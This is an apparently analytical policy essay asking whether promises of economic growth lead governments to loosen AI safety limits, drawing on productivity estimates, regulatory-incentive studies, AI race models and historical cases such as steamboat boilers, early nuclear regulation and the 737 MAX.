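Soto and colleagues suggest that gains on single tasks don't carry over to the firm as a whole. A programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code and now does it in half the time saves 15% of the week. But if every change waits for the same overworked reviewer, the company releases no more software than before.

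Executives' answers fit this explanation. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports that more than two thirds of surveyed executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They report in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that these executives were more positive, but that their measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived.

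None of this refutes the forecasts, because productivity gains from earlier technologies came years after the investment, and only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The executives Yotzov surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year, near the bottom of the OECD range. A government that promises more is relying on gains that haven't happened yet.

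### How 1.3 points became £400 billion

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee converted the OECD's range from percentage points into pounds in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report calling for stronger AI safety rules. The MPs wrote that AI could add up to £38 billion to the UK's output each year and make the economy "up to £400 billion larger after ten years".

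If £38 billion is 1.3% of the economy, the estimate starts from a GDP of about £2.9 trillion. Growth of 1.3% a year, compounded over ten years, adds 13.8%, or £403 billion. The same calculation with other forecasts gives very different amounts.

| Yearly gain in labour productivity | Extra output in year ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points (Acemoglu, as Filippucci and colleagues cite him) | £29 billion |
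| 0.4 points (bottom of the OECD range) | £119 billion |
| 0.9 points (top of the OECD's 2024 range) | £274 billion |
| 1.3 points (top of the OECD's 2025 range) | £403 billion |

The 0.9 comes from Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an earlier estimate for the United States. The OECD's upper figure rose by almost half in about a year, mainly because the economists revised their assumptions about adoption and added a faster scenario. Under the break-even formula for a one-off gamble, the growth in the top row would justify a 0.2% risk of extinction and the growth in the bottom row about 2%.

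"Up to" is accurate but leaves out the low end of the range, £119 billion. The larger figure also depends on British firms adopting AI as quickly as people adopted mobile phones. The OECD team had no comparable data on how many British firms use AI now, so they estimated the current level of adoption from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries.

The MPs also assumed that a rise in output per hour would produce an equal rise in total output, which is true only if people work as many hours as before. The executives in Yotzov's study expect productivity to rise by 1.4% but output by only 0.8%, because they plan to employ fewer people. If the whole British economy followed that pattern, the £400 billion would shrink to about £230 billion. The loss would be smaller if displaced workers found other jobs, as they may well do.

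### The price of complying

Estimates of what AI rules cost mostly concern ordinary business software. The EU AI Act classes systems used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, and their makers must document them, check their training data and provide for human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, puts the cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes the figure to the European Commission without naming a document.

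The Commission's original estimate was lower. In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed Act, it put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could cost the supplier another €3,000–7,500, and human oversight would cost the user €5,000–8,000 a year. The highest of these figures add up to €22,500 in the first year, less than the bottom of the range Mills gives. The newer figure may cover more duties, but it is weak evidence without the original document.

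A per-system figure can also hide a small company's largest expense. The 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with no quality management system would need €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A medical device maker already has such a system, but a ten-person start-up selling software to screen job applicants probably doesn't, and could spend more on compliance than on its product.

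A rule that covers only frontier models would spare both companies. Carollo and colleagues say that "a handful of companies" dominate American model training, and name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. Because of its compute and revenue thresholds, a law such as California's SB 53 probably applies its strictest duties to few other firms. If it covered ten companies and each spent $50 million a year on tests, audits and security, the total would be $500 million, or 0.06% of annual US spending on data centres and their equipment.

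### The price of waiting

The larger cost would come if a regulator made a company hold back a model. Suppose regulators delay a new frontier model by three months, and British firms gain nothing from AI until it arrives. The economy would then run three months behind, which would cost about £9.5 billion a year on the MPs' highest figure.

But firms could still use every model already on the market while they waited. The OECD forecast is based on the abilities of models from 2023, with better software around them. The £400 billion therefore depends on accountants, banks and hospitals learning to use what they can already buy, and strictly speaking none of it depends on the next frontier model. For a minister who wants that money, training and computer systems matter more than release dates.

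Delay would cost far more if Hanson's forecast were right. With growth of 45% a year, a three-month delay would leave output at any given time about 9% lower than it would have been without the delay. But AI that could do every human job could also do the jobs of weapons scientists and hackers, so strict limits would cost the most when going without them is most dangerous. A government can't fairly compare the benefits of that AI with the risks of today's office software.

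The White House gives no separate estimate for AI safety rules. Its chapter estimates that the administration's deregulation across the whole economy will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth for two decades. Because that estimate includes changes to things like pipeline permits, it is of very little use for judging the cost of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

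### What happened after Europe regulated data

The best evidence that a digital rule can hurt growth comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to American firms, EU firms had 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. The method assumes the two markets would otherwise have moved together, and the study covered only the first months, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply the law.

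Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied products instead, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run. Some of the apps that left had little value, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so with fewer arriving, users eventually miss out on some good ones.

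Established firms also cut back on data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms cut their data storage by 26% and processing by 15%, as if the law had made data about 20% more expensive.

These large effects are a good reason to be careful with rules that apply to every small developer, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a frontier-only rule. GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including two students with an app, who would fall outside a frontier-only rule because they can't afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The three studies also measure losses to businesses and app users without putting a value on the privacy people gained, whereas a fair test of a safety rule would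 have to count the harm it prevented.

### Do safety rules pay for themselves through trust?

Supporters of regulation often reply that it will increase growth. The British MPs argue that the UK needs AI to spread through its economy and that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". They also hope Britain can sell AI testing and assurance to other countries. If they are right, there is no trade-off between regulation and growth, at least for rules that people notice and believe in.

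Surveys only partly support this argument. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, but 66% already used it regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it, so the MPs' claim is too strong. Distrust could still keep people from using AI for things that matter more to them, such as medical advice or their savings, and much of the economic gain may come from these uses.

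Firms that weren't using AI most often told the US Census Bureau that it didn't apply to their business, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024). Lack of trust may therefore not be the main obstacle to business adoption, and a safety law would do little to persuade firms that see no use for AI.

An experiment with more than a thousand American managers provides evidence against the MPs' view. In *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups of these managers information about possible AI regulation. Those who read it attached more importance to safety, privacy and bias, but were less willing to adopt AI. They also wanted to spend more on planning for ethical problems and less on training staff and buying software.

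The managers were reacting to rules for businesses that use AI, and those rules would have given them extra work. A limit on frontier models puts the work on the developer, and a hospital or bank that buys the model might be glad that someone else has tested it. The experiment also measured the managers' immediate intentions, before any customers could have become more trusting. It is still better evidence than the MPs offer for their claim. It suggests that a government hoping to encourage adoption through regulation should put as few duties as possible on adopters.

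## How does a growth goal reach the officials who set the limits?

Ministers promise growth, but civil servants usually decide whether an AI model passes a safety test, and they may not care whether the promise comes true. The promise will affect their decisions only if something changes what they have to do, or what they stand to gain or lose. A law can require them to consider growth, or their agency may have the job of promoting the industry it regulates. Their careers may depend on the local economy, or their region may depend on a single employer. They may also fear that another state will get ahead. Most of the quantitative evidence comes from pollution control, where the effects of lax regulation can be measured in the air and water.

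### A legal duty to consider growth

A growth duty legally requires a regulator to consider economic growth in its work. Britain imposes one on many of its regulators.

Suppose a regulator wants every frontier model to spend three months in testing before release. Normally it would have to show that the tests reduce the danger. Under a growth duty, it must also consider what the delay would cost and be ready to explain why the tests are worth it. The developer can estimate its lost sales, but nobody can say how many attacks the tests would prevent. If the developer might also go to court, a cautious official may settle for six weeks, even though nobody has told the official to accept more risk.

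The duty could also favour regulation. A rule that covers only a few frontier developers costs little compared with what they spend on data centres, so an honest calculation might support it. The outcome depends largely on how ministers and judges expect the regulator to weigh growth against safety.

Many American states have gone further and forbidden their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) compared when states passed these "no more stringent" laws and how much the laws covered, and found that economic competition between states was driving their spread. A legislature that wants to attract investment can therefore bind officials who don't share that aim, even after the legislators have left. Woods did not measure how much pollution the laws cause, however. A growth duty is also weaker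 than these laws, because it leaves the regulator free to decide that safety matters more.

If a growth duty were loosening AI limits, draft rules would tend to be stricter than final ones, and regulators would give harm to growth as the reason for the change. The AI equivalent of a "no more stringent" law would be a national law that stopped states or regions from adding their own rules.

### An agency that promotes the industry it regulates

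An agency has a dual mandate if it must both promote an industry and keep it safe, as the American regulators of nuclear power and aviation once had to. People can easily see a new factory open, but it is hard to notice an accident that was prevented. Officials with limited time will therefore tend to put more of it into promotion, which earns them more credit.

The effect of a growth goal on regulators is hard to measure because a country normally has only one regulator for each industry, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Chinese provinces allow a rough comparison because each has two leaders with different jobs. The governor is mainly responsible for promoting growth, while the party secretary carries out central policy and keeps order. Jia (2013), in *Pollution for Promotion*, found that industrial pollution rose when a governor had more to gain from growth. She found no such effect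 for party secretaries and suggests that their different duties may be the reason. But growth also mattered less to a party secretary's chances of promotion, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from their duties or from the weaker incentive.

Giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies doesn't completely solve the problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has never had the job of promoting steel, yet in the 1970s and 1980s it and its state partners were more lenient with steelworks that might close.

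In AI, the body to watch is one that both tests models and courts the companies that make them. A new name or mission statement would be weak evidence that promoting the industry had taken priority over testing. Stronger evidence would be that the body tested fewer models, gave developers a say over what it published, or had no power to act when a model failed a test.

### Officials promoted for growth

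Jia mainly studied how governors' ambition affects pollution, using 30 Chinese provinces from 1993 to 2010, when growth could help a governor win promotion. Growth helped most if the governor had a connection to the top leadership. Jia counted governors as connected in any year when a former colleague sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven to nine people who run the Communist Party. The party reshuffled the committee every five years, so governors already in office could gain or lose a connection without doing anything themselves. Jia compared the same governors with and without a connection.

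When governors were connected, the organic pollution in their provinces' industrial waste water was about 12% higher. It was about 9% higher relative to GDP, so greater output explains only part of the increase. Industrial sulphur dioxide rose by about 8%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Droughts provided another test, because they reduce hydropower and make coal more attractive. Coal-fired generation rose by about 4% in a drought, and by about 9% if the governor was connected.

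Pollution was falling over the period, so the connected governors slowed the decline. The sample is also small, since only 47 of the 474 yearly observations come from governors whose status changed. Connected governors might have received more money from Beijing, but Jia found that this couldn't explain all her results. Officials couldn't have created the whole effect by falsifying their statistics either, because she also found it in satellite data in the published version, *Pollution for promotion* (2025).

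The timing of promotions also seems to matter. *Environmental Political Business Cycles*, a study of Chinese prefectures from 2002 to 2010, found that fine-particle pollution rose in the years before a local leader changed posts. Relaxing pollution enforcement was one way for leaders to finish a term with good economic figures.

If officials respond this strongly to rewards for growth, a government could reward them for safety too. China tried this in 2004 by giving each province "death ceilings", limits on the number of people killed in various kinds of accident. Officials in a province that went over a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave their city officials safety incentives. But for every kind of accident, the number of provinces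 reporting a given total changed abruptly at the ceiling.

If a province has a ceiling of 100 road deaths, better policing might cut its total from 120 to around 100, but luck would still decide whether it ended the year at 99 or 101. If many provinces report 99 and hardly any report 101, someone is probably adjusting the count. The programme may well have saved lives, but it also gave officials a reason to misreport the deaths used to judge it, so some of the larger fall in deaths could be misreporting.

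Outside measurement helps only if the firms doing it stay independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examined Chinese cities after a reform that assigned outside firms to run their pollution monitors. Cities began buying more from the firms that measured their air, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed the contracts. The reform had no effect on these purchases where the official was 58 or older and so had little prospect of promotion.

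Targets can still do some good. Kahn, Li and Zhao studied what happened when Beijing changed its promotion criteria to reward cleaner water at borders. Local officials reduced pollution on the measures that counted towards promotion, according to Plausibly Exogenous's summary in *Promotion* (2024). This finding does not extend to pollutants outside the criteria.

A minister in a democracy who has promised a certain number of data centres by the next election is in a similar position to an official whose promotion is decided by a committee. If this pressure were affecting AI policy, officials would relax rules shortly before elections or investment summits, especially where someone was counting the investment. Reported figures would also cluster suspiciously just within numerical safety targets. Developers might report training runs just under 10^26 FLOP, and a ministry with a target for serious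 AI incidents might classify the last few as minor to meet the target.

### An employer that might leave

A region that depends on one company has a reason to treat it leniently, regardless of who its officials are or what they want. When Bethlehem Steel decided in the early 1980s to close its plant in Lackawanna, New York, 7,300 people stood to lose their jobs, and the company's taxes funded half the town's budget.

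In *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, Deily and Gray (1989) examined whether American regulators took such losses into account. They collected data from 1977 to 1986 on 49 steel plants, nearly all the country's large integrated works. The government was introducing stricter air-quality standards while the industry was collapsing, and 21 of the plants had closed or mostly closed by the end of 1987. Deily and Gray estimated each plant's chance of closing from factors such as its age, size and exposure to imports. They then counted how often regulators inspected the plant, penalized it or took other action against it.

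Regulators took 5% fewer actions against a plant for every 10-percentage-point rise in its chance of closing. A plant with a 60% chance of closing would therefore have faced nearly a fifth fewer actions than an otherwise similar plant with a 20% chance. Big local employers also faced fewer actions. A plant that employed twice as large a share of local workers as another could expect roughly 15% fewer.

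Regulators do seem to have been protecting jobs. Large employers got lighter treatment than others with the same chance of closing, and the danger of closure reduced enforcement only in counties with unemployment above 7.2%. A wish to avoid wasting money on expensive filters for a plant about to shut could explain part of the leniency, but not these two patterns. Deily and Gray also concluded that regulators were protecting jobs, using a simpler model, in a 1991 journal article.

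The regulators had some reason to worry, because plants that expected heavier enforcement were more likely to close. But leniency also meant less compliance. In a later study of steelworks, Gray and Deily (1996) found that more enforcement led to more compliance. The regulators were lenient in how often they acted, so anyone who read only the air-quality standards would have missed it.

Unlike steelmakers in 1980, AI developers get their power over governments from the investment they might make next year, and that power depends on whether they could really take the investment elsewhere. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), the political scientist David Konisky draws on Kathryn Harrison's argument that three things matter: whether a threat to leave is credible, how much the loss would hurt, and how much giving in would hurt politicians. A developer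 can credibly threaten to build its next data centre in another country if the rules on building are too strict. But moving the data centre wouldn't exempt the developer from a rule on selling models, because that rule applies to anyone selling to customers in the country.

If governments' dependence on AI companies were loosening limits on AI, governments would probably make concessions after companies threatened to leave, and mainly to companies with large local projects. For example, a regulator might fine a foreign developer for a breach but only send a letter to a domestic developer for a similar one. Testing this would require comparing how regulators treated different companies after similar breaches, which won't be possible until enough breaches have occurred.

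### Do states copy each other's leniency?

A government can loosen its rules without any company asking, because it expects a neighbour to loosen its own. In a "race to the bottom", every state relaxes its standards to attract investment, so no state gains an advantage and all of them end up with more pollution.

The theory predicts that states will follow their competitors in reducing inspections but not in increasing them, and researchers can test this. Suppose Ohio inspects factories more often than the states it competes with. When they cut back, Ohio should cut back too, to avoid losing business. If Ohio already inspects less often than they do, it has no reason to react when they inspect more.

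Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for a race to the bottom in how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States clearly reacted to their competitors, but in both directions, and Konisky wrote in his paper on susceptibility that the results supported a race to the top as well as one to the bottom. He also expected states with slow growth, mobile industries or a lot of polluting industry to be more susceptible to a race to the bottom, but found little sign of it. Only small economies seemed somewhat more responsive.

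Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the lopsided pattern in the regulation of surface mining. Konisky and Woods later wrote *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which used 35 years of data on mining and air pollution and found robust evidence that states do weaken regulation in response to each other. In mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. The newer study should carry more weight because it covers a much longer period and Konisky had previously found otherwise. It doesn't cover water or hazardous waste, though, so his earlier finding may still hold for those.

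All these states were enforcing federal laws, which limited how lax they could become. Countries that regulate AI have no such minimum. A lopsided pattern would also be hard to establish with any confidence, because there are only a handful of national AI laws and they were passed in different years. Evidence of one would be a government that relaxes its rules soon after a competitor does but doesn't respond when competitors tighten theirs.

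Rivalry can also begin with a misreading. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, the legal scholar Claire Boine points out that China's 2017 AI plan never mentioned the United States. Americans nevertheless came to see it as the start of a new Cold War, and the controls they adopted in response probably pushed China to become self-reliant faster. Her examples, mainly chip subsidies, export controls and military aid to Taiwan, are good evidence that rivalry makes governments spend money and restrict trade, but they don't show that it made anyone loosen a safety limit.

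### A race in which the winner takes everything

Competition for factories is fairly mild, because a state that loses one can try for the next. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with only one prize, the first very powerful AI. The competitors in the model are development teams, but they could equally be countries.

Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

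Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster, but the team causes that disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

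s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams would choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would choose 0.2, giving 80%. Extra rivals increase the danger because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

How much risk teams take depends on what they know about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If all teams know each other's skill, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and it takes few when a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

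| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5, five teams | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The lower rows show less risk because skill matters more relative to cutting corners, and because the teams mind less if a rival wins. In these rows, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1% when each team knows only its own skill, which is an exception to the rule about rivals. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

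In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's skill, including their own, than when they know some or all skills. But publishing everyone's skill can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all skills are public and 78% if they are private.

These results depend on strong assumptions: there is one prize, precautions always slow a team down, and the teams choose once, with no chance to watch each other or make a deal. The last assumption matters most for the finding about information. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can stop developing at any time. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if its rivals did. If the firms can't monitor each other well, they get stuck in a war of attrition, with each waiting for the others to stop first. Better information would help them,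 because each firm could see that its rivals had kept their word. A government deciding whether to publish how advanced its laboratories are would therefore need to know whether an agreement was possible. Without one, news that a rival is close could make everyone less careful.

According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if the laboratories also published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real laboratories publish late and withhold some results, so they would slow down less. In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about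 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the gap is illustrative. If the laboratories instead kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only to 54%.

People behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. However, this was only a game, and a finance minister has more to lose than the participants did.

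Self-interest does not always favour racing either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain they are about it. In the model, a selfish state prefers to pause if uncontrolled AI would do enough harm.

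If governments set AI limits in response to rivalry, they would be most lenient when the race was close or they were behind, and they would give up rules that slow development before rules that only cost money. For example, they might drop a mandatory wait before release but keep a requirement to publish a safety framework. A government that relaxed its rules while far ahead would probably have some other reason, unless it had misjudged its lead.

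### When competition raises standards

Competition can also make rules stricter. A carmaker that exports to a large market with strict emission limits has to build cleaner cars, and may find it cheaper to build all its cars that way. It then has little reason to oppose the same limits at home, and may even welcome them if they hurt local competitors that don't export. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state whose car standards others copied.

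Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, studies how such limits have spread upwards from country to country. She also cites Prakash and Potoski, who found that countries take up ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, when their main export markets have done so. Konisky describes a study by Fredriksson and Millimet that found some evidence of a similar effect within the United States. States responded to changes in competitors that already had stricter environmental policies but ignored changes in laxer ones, which is the reverse of a race to the bottom. Fredriksson and Millimet measured what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution, whereas Konisky and Woods measured enforcement, and a state could plausibly copy its neighbour's standards while doing less to enforce them.

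The pressure toward stricter standards should be fairly strong for some AI rules. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will want to sell the same one everywhere, and it can reuse the test results from one large market in the others. If this were happening, developers would follow the strictest large market's testing rules worldwide, and smaller countries would copy those rules with little resistance from the industry.

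This effect should be weaker for rules about how people use a model. A developer can switch a feature off for European customers and leave it on for everyone else, or release a model later in the strict market. A carmaker can't easily do the same with an engine. A rule that applies only when a developer sells a model also doesn't address the dangers of using it inside the company.

Copying a large market's rule doesn't always make a state's own rule stricter. When New York switched to California's definition of a frontier model, companies had one definition to follow instead of two, but New York's rules no longer covered distilled models.

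## What happened to safety limits in earlier technology booms?

People expected steamboats, nuclear power and air travel to make countries richer, but each technology could kill dozens or hundreds of people in one accident. That makes them a closer match for AI than factory pollution, which does its damage gradually. Historians can look up what officials knew about the danger, what they allowed and what happened next. But most of these cases became famous because they ended in disaster, so they are poor evidence of how often the hope of growth causes disasters.

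### The boiler inspector's five dollars

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers and crews travelled about 50 million miles by steamboat on America's western rivers in 1825 and two billion in 1852. Boilers repeatedly exploded. An explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, and another near Memphis killed about 60 in 1830. Congress considered safety laws after both explosions but didn't pass any. It did pay the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. The institute's researchers blew some up in a quarry, and by 1836 they had drafted a bill requiring a minimum thickness for boiler plates and a test at three times normal operating pressure.

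Congress finally acted in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, but it left out nearly all of the institute's technical advice. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) describes the new inspections. A boat's owner or master asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to examine the boat and another five for the boilers. The inspector only had to find the boilers "fit for use". Boats passed through many districts, so owners could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. The courts did little to deter violations either. In ten years federal prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine convictions, and six of those convicted had all or part of their penalties remitted.

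A second Act, in 1852, put inspectors on a salary and sent the fees to the Treasury. It also let them license engineers and created a board of nine supervisors who could write new rules. Congress set the boiler test pressure at one and a half times working pressure, half what the institute had recommended. Mashaw found no scientific reason for the change and concludes that the real improvement was in who did the inspections. Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported at the time that inspectors could excuse some owners for 90 days after the law took effect in January 1853.

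Averaging the yearly figures in Langlois and colleagues gives the following record for the western rivers.

| | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before either Act | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852, under the first Act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second Act | 2 | 28 |

Boilers were getting safer throughout this period as builders improved their pumps, gauges and ironwork, which made the 1838 Act look as effective as the 1852 Act. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act and a clear one from the 1852 Act. Explosions between 1853 and 1860 were about 63% below what the earlier trend predicted. New safety equipment also spread just before 1852, so the Act may account for somewhat less than the full reduction.

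Cruder comparisons make the law look more effective. A contemporary newspaper compared 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act with 315 in the five years after. The earlier figure came from press reports, which Mashaw says were almost certainly exaggerated. Later press counts were nearly twice the inspectors', but even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths fell by 60%. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) puts the improvement over 30 years at roughly thirtyfold, from one death per 55,174 people carried to one per 1.7 million, but that includes any improvement that would have happened without the Act.

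The public thought the situation was getting worse because deaths from explosions rose about eightfold between 1825 and 1852, from 30 a year to nearly 240. This happened because so many more people were travelling, even though the risk of dying in an explosion fell by four fifths for each mile travelled.

It is less clear that hopes of growth kept Congress from regulating steamboats. Members worried about private property and about how little they knew of boiler design, and owners complained about the burden of regulation. The steamboat record is better evidence of how commercial pressure affected inspectors after Congress passed a law.

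### A reactor near Detroit

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make weapons. The country did not urgently need the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's official history, attributes the hurry to develop nuclear power mainly to concern for American prestige and fear that the Soviet Union would get ahead. The AEC's case therefore involves rivalry at least as much as growth. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

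In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor, called a fast breeder, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Outside safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concluded that nobody yet knew enough to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. That June, while the application was still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told Congress that he intended to go to the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved construction in August by three to one. One who voted in favor said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program". The commission refused to give the governor of Michigan the advisers' report.

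In the commissioners' defence, they had issued only a conditional construction permit, and the companies still had to settle the safety questions before they could get a licence to operate. But a regulator who waits until a plant is finished has to tell its owners to remove things they have already paid for. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island pointed out in 1979 that a company at that stage has usually spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the regulator may be reluctant to order major changes. The Lake Erie reactor eventually opened, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone outside the plant.

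Growth then overloaded the AEC's regulatory staff. In the late 1960s utilities ordered dozens of reactors, many of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, though they had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. From 1965 to 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each person had nearly five times as many cases.

The most worrying evidence came from tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971. Researchers drained the cooling water through a break in a model reactor with a nine-inch core, then turned on the emergency supply. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to settle whether emergency cooling would work in one, but Walker and Wellock report that the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in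 Congress. The commission was under pressure to license plants faster, and it wanted political support for more breeder reactors. It had already diverted money to breeder reactors from safety research on ordinary ones.

The AEC was sometimes strict. It responded to the tests with interim standards that would make some plants run at lower power. In 1971 it also proposed cutting the permitted release of radioactive material by a factor of about 100, and the industry protested. But most plants already released less than 3% of the permitted amount into water and less than 1% into the air, so the cut probably cost them less than it sounds. The AEC found it harder to be strict about an uncertain danger when the remedy would have caused delays.

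Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Critics had long complained that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but much of the urgency came from the energy crisis, and President Nixon wanted a new agency that would license plants more quickly.

### Aviation, oil, Fukushima and the banks

Until 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was similarly responsible for both promoting air travel and keeping it safe. In May of that year, a plane operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing low-fare airline, caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. In February, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence from scratch. Congress responded to the crash by making safety the FAA's highest priority and cutting back its duty to promote air travel, although the law still tells it to encourage civil aeronautics.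 The legislators who settled the final text said they did not intend to require any change in how the FAA worked.

The FAA has always relied on manufacturers' employees for some of its checks, and from 2005 it let companies choose and manage those employees. Boeing designed the 737 MAX under pressure from a more efficient Airbus, and told airlines that 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training to fly it. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. As with steamboats, the firm under inspection had too much influence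 over the inspector. Congress tightened the supervision of company inspectors in 2020.

The US Minerals Management Service had a financial interest in the offshore drilling whose safety it regulated. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars in royalties from them. In the early 2000s, studies for the agency raised doubts about whether blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, could cut through drill pipe in deep water. In April 2010, a blowout preventer failed to seal a well under the *Deepwater Horizon* rig. An explosion killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By October 2011, the government had split leasing, revenue collection and safety regulation among three offices.

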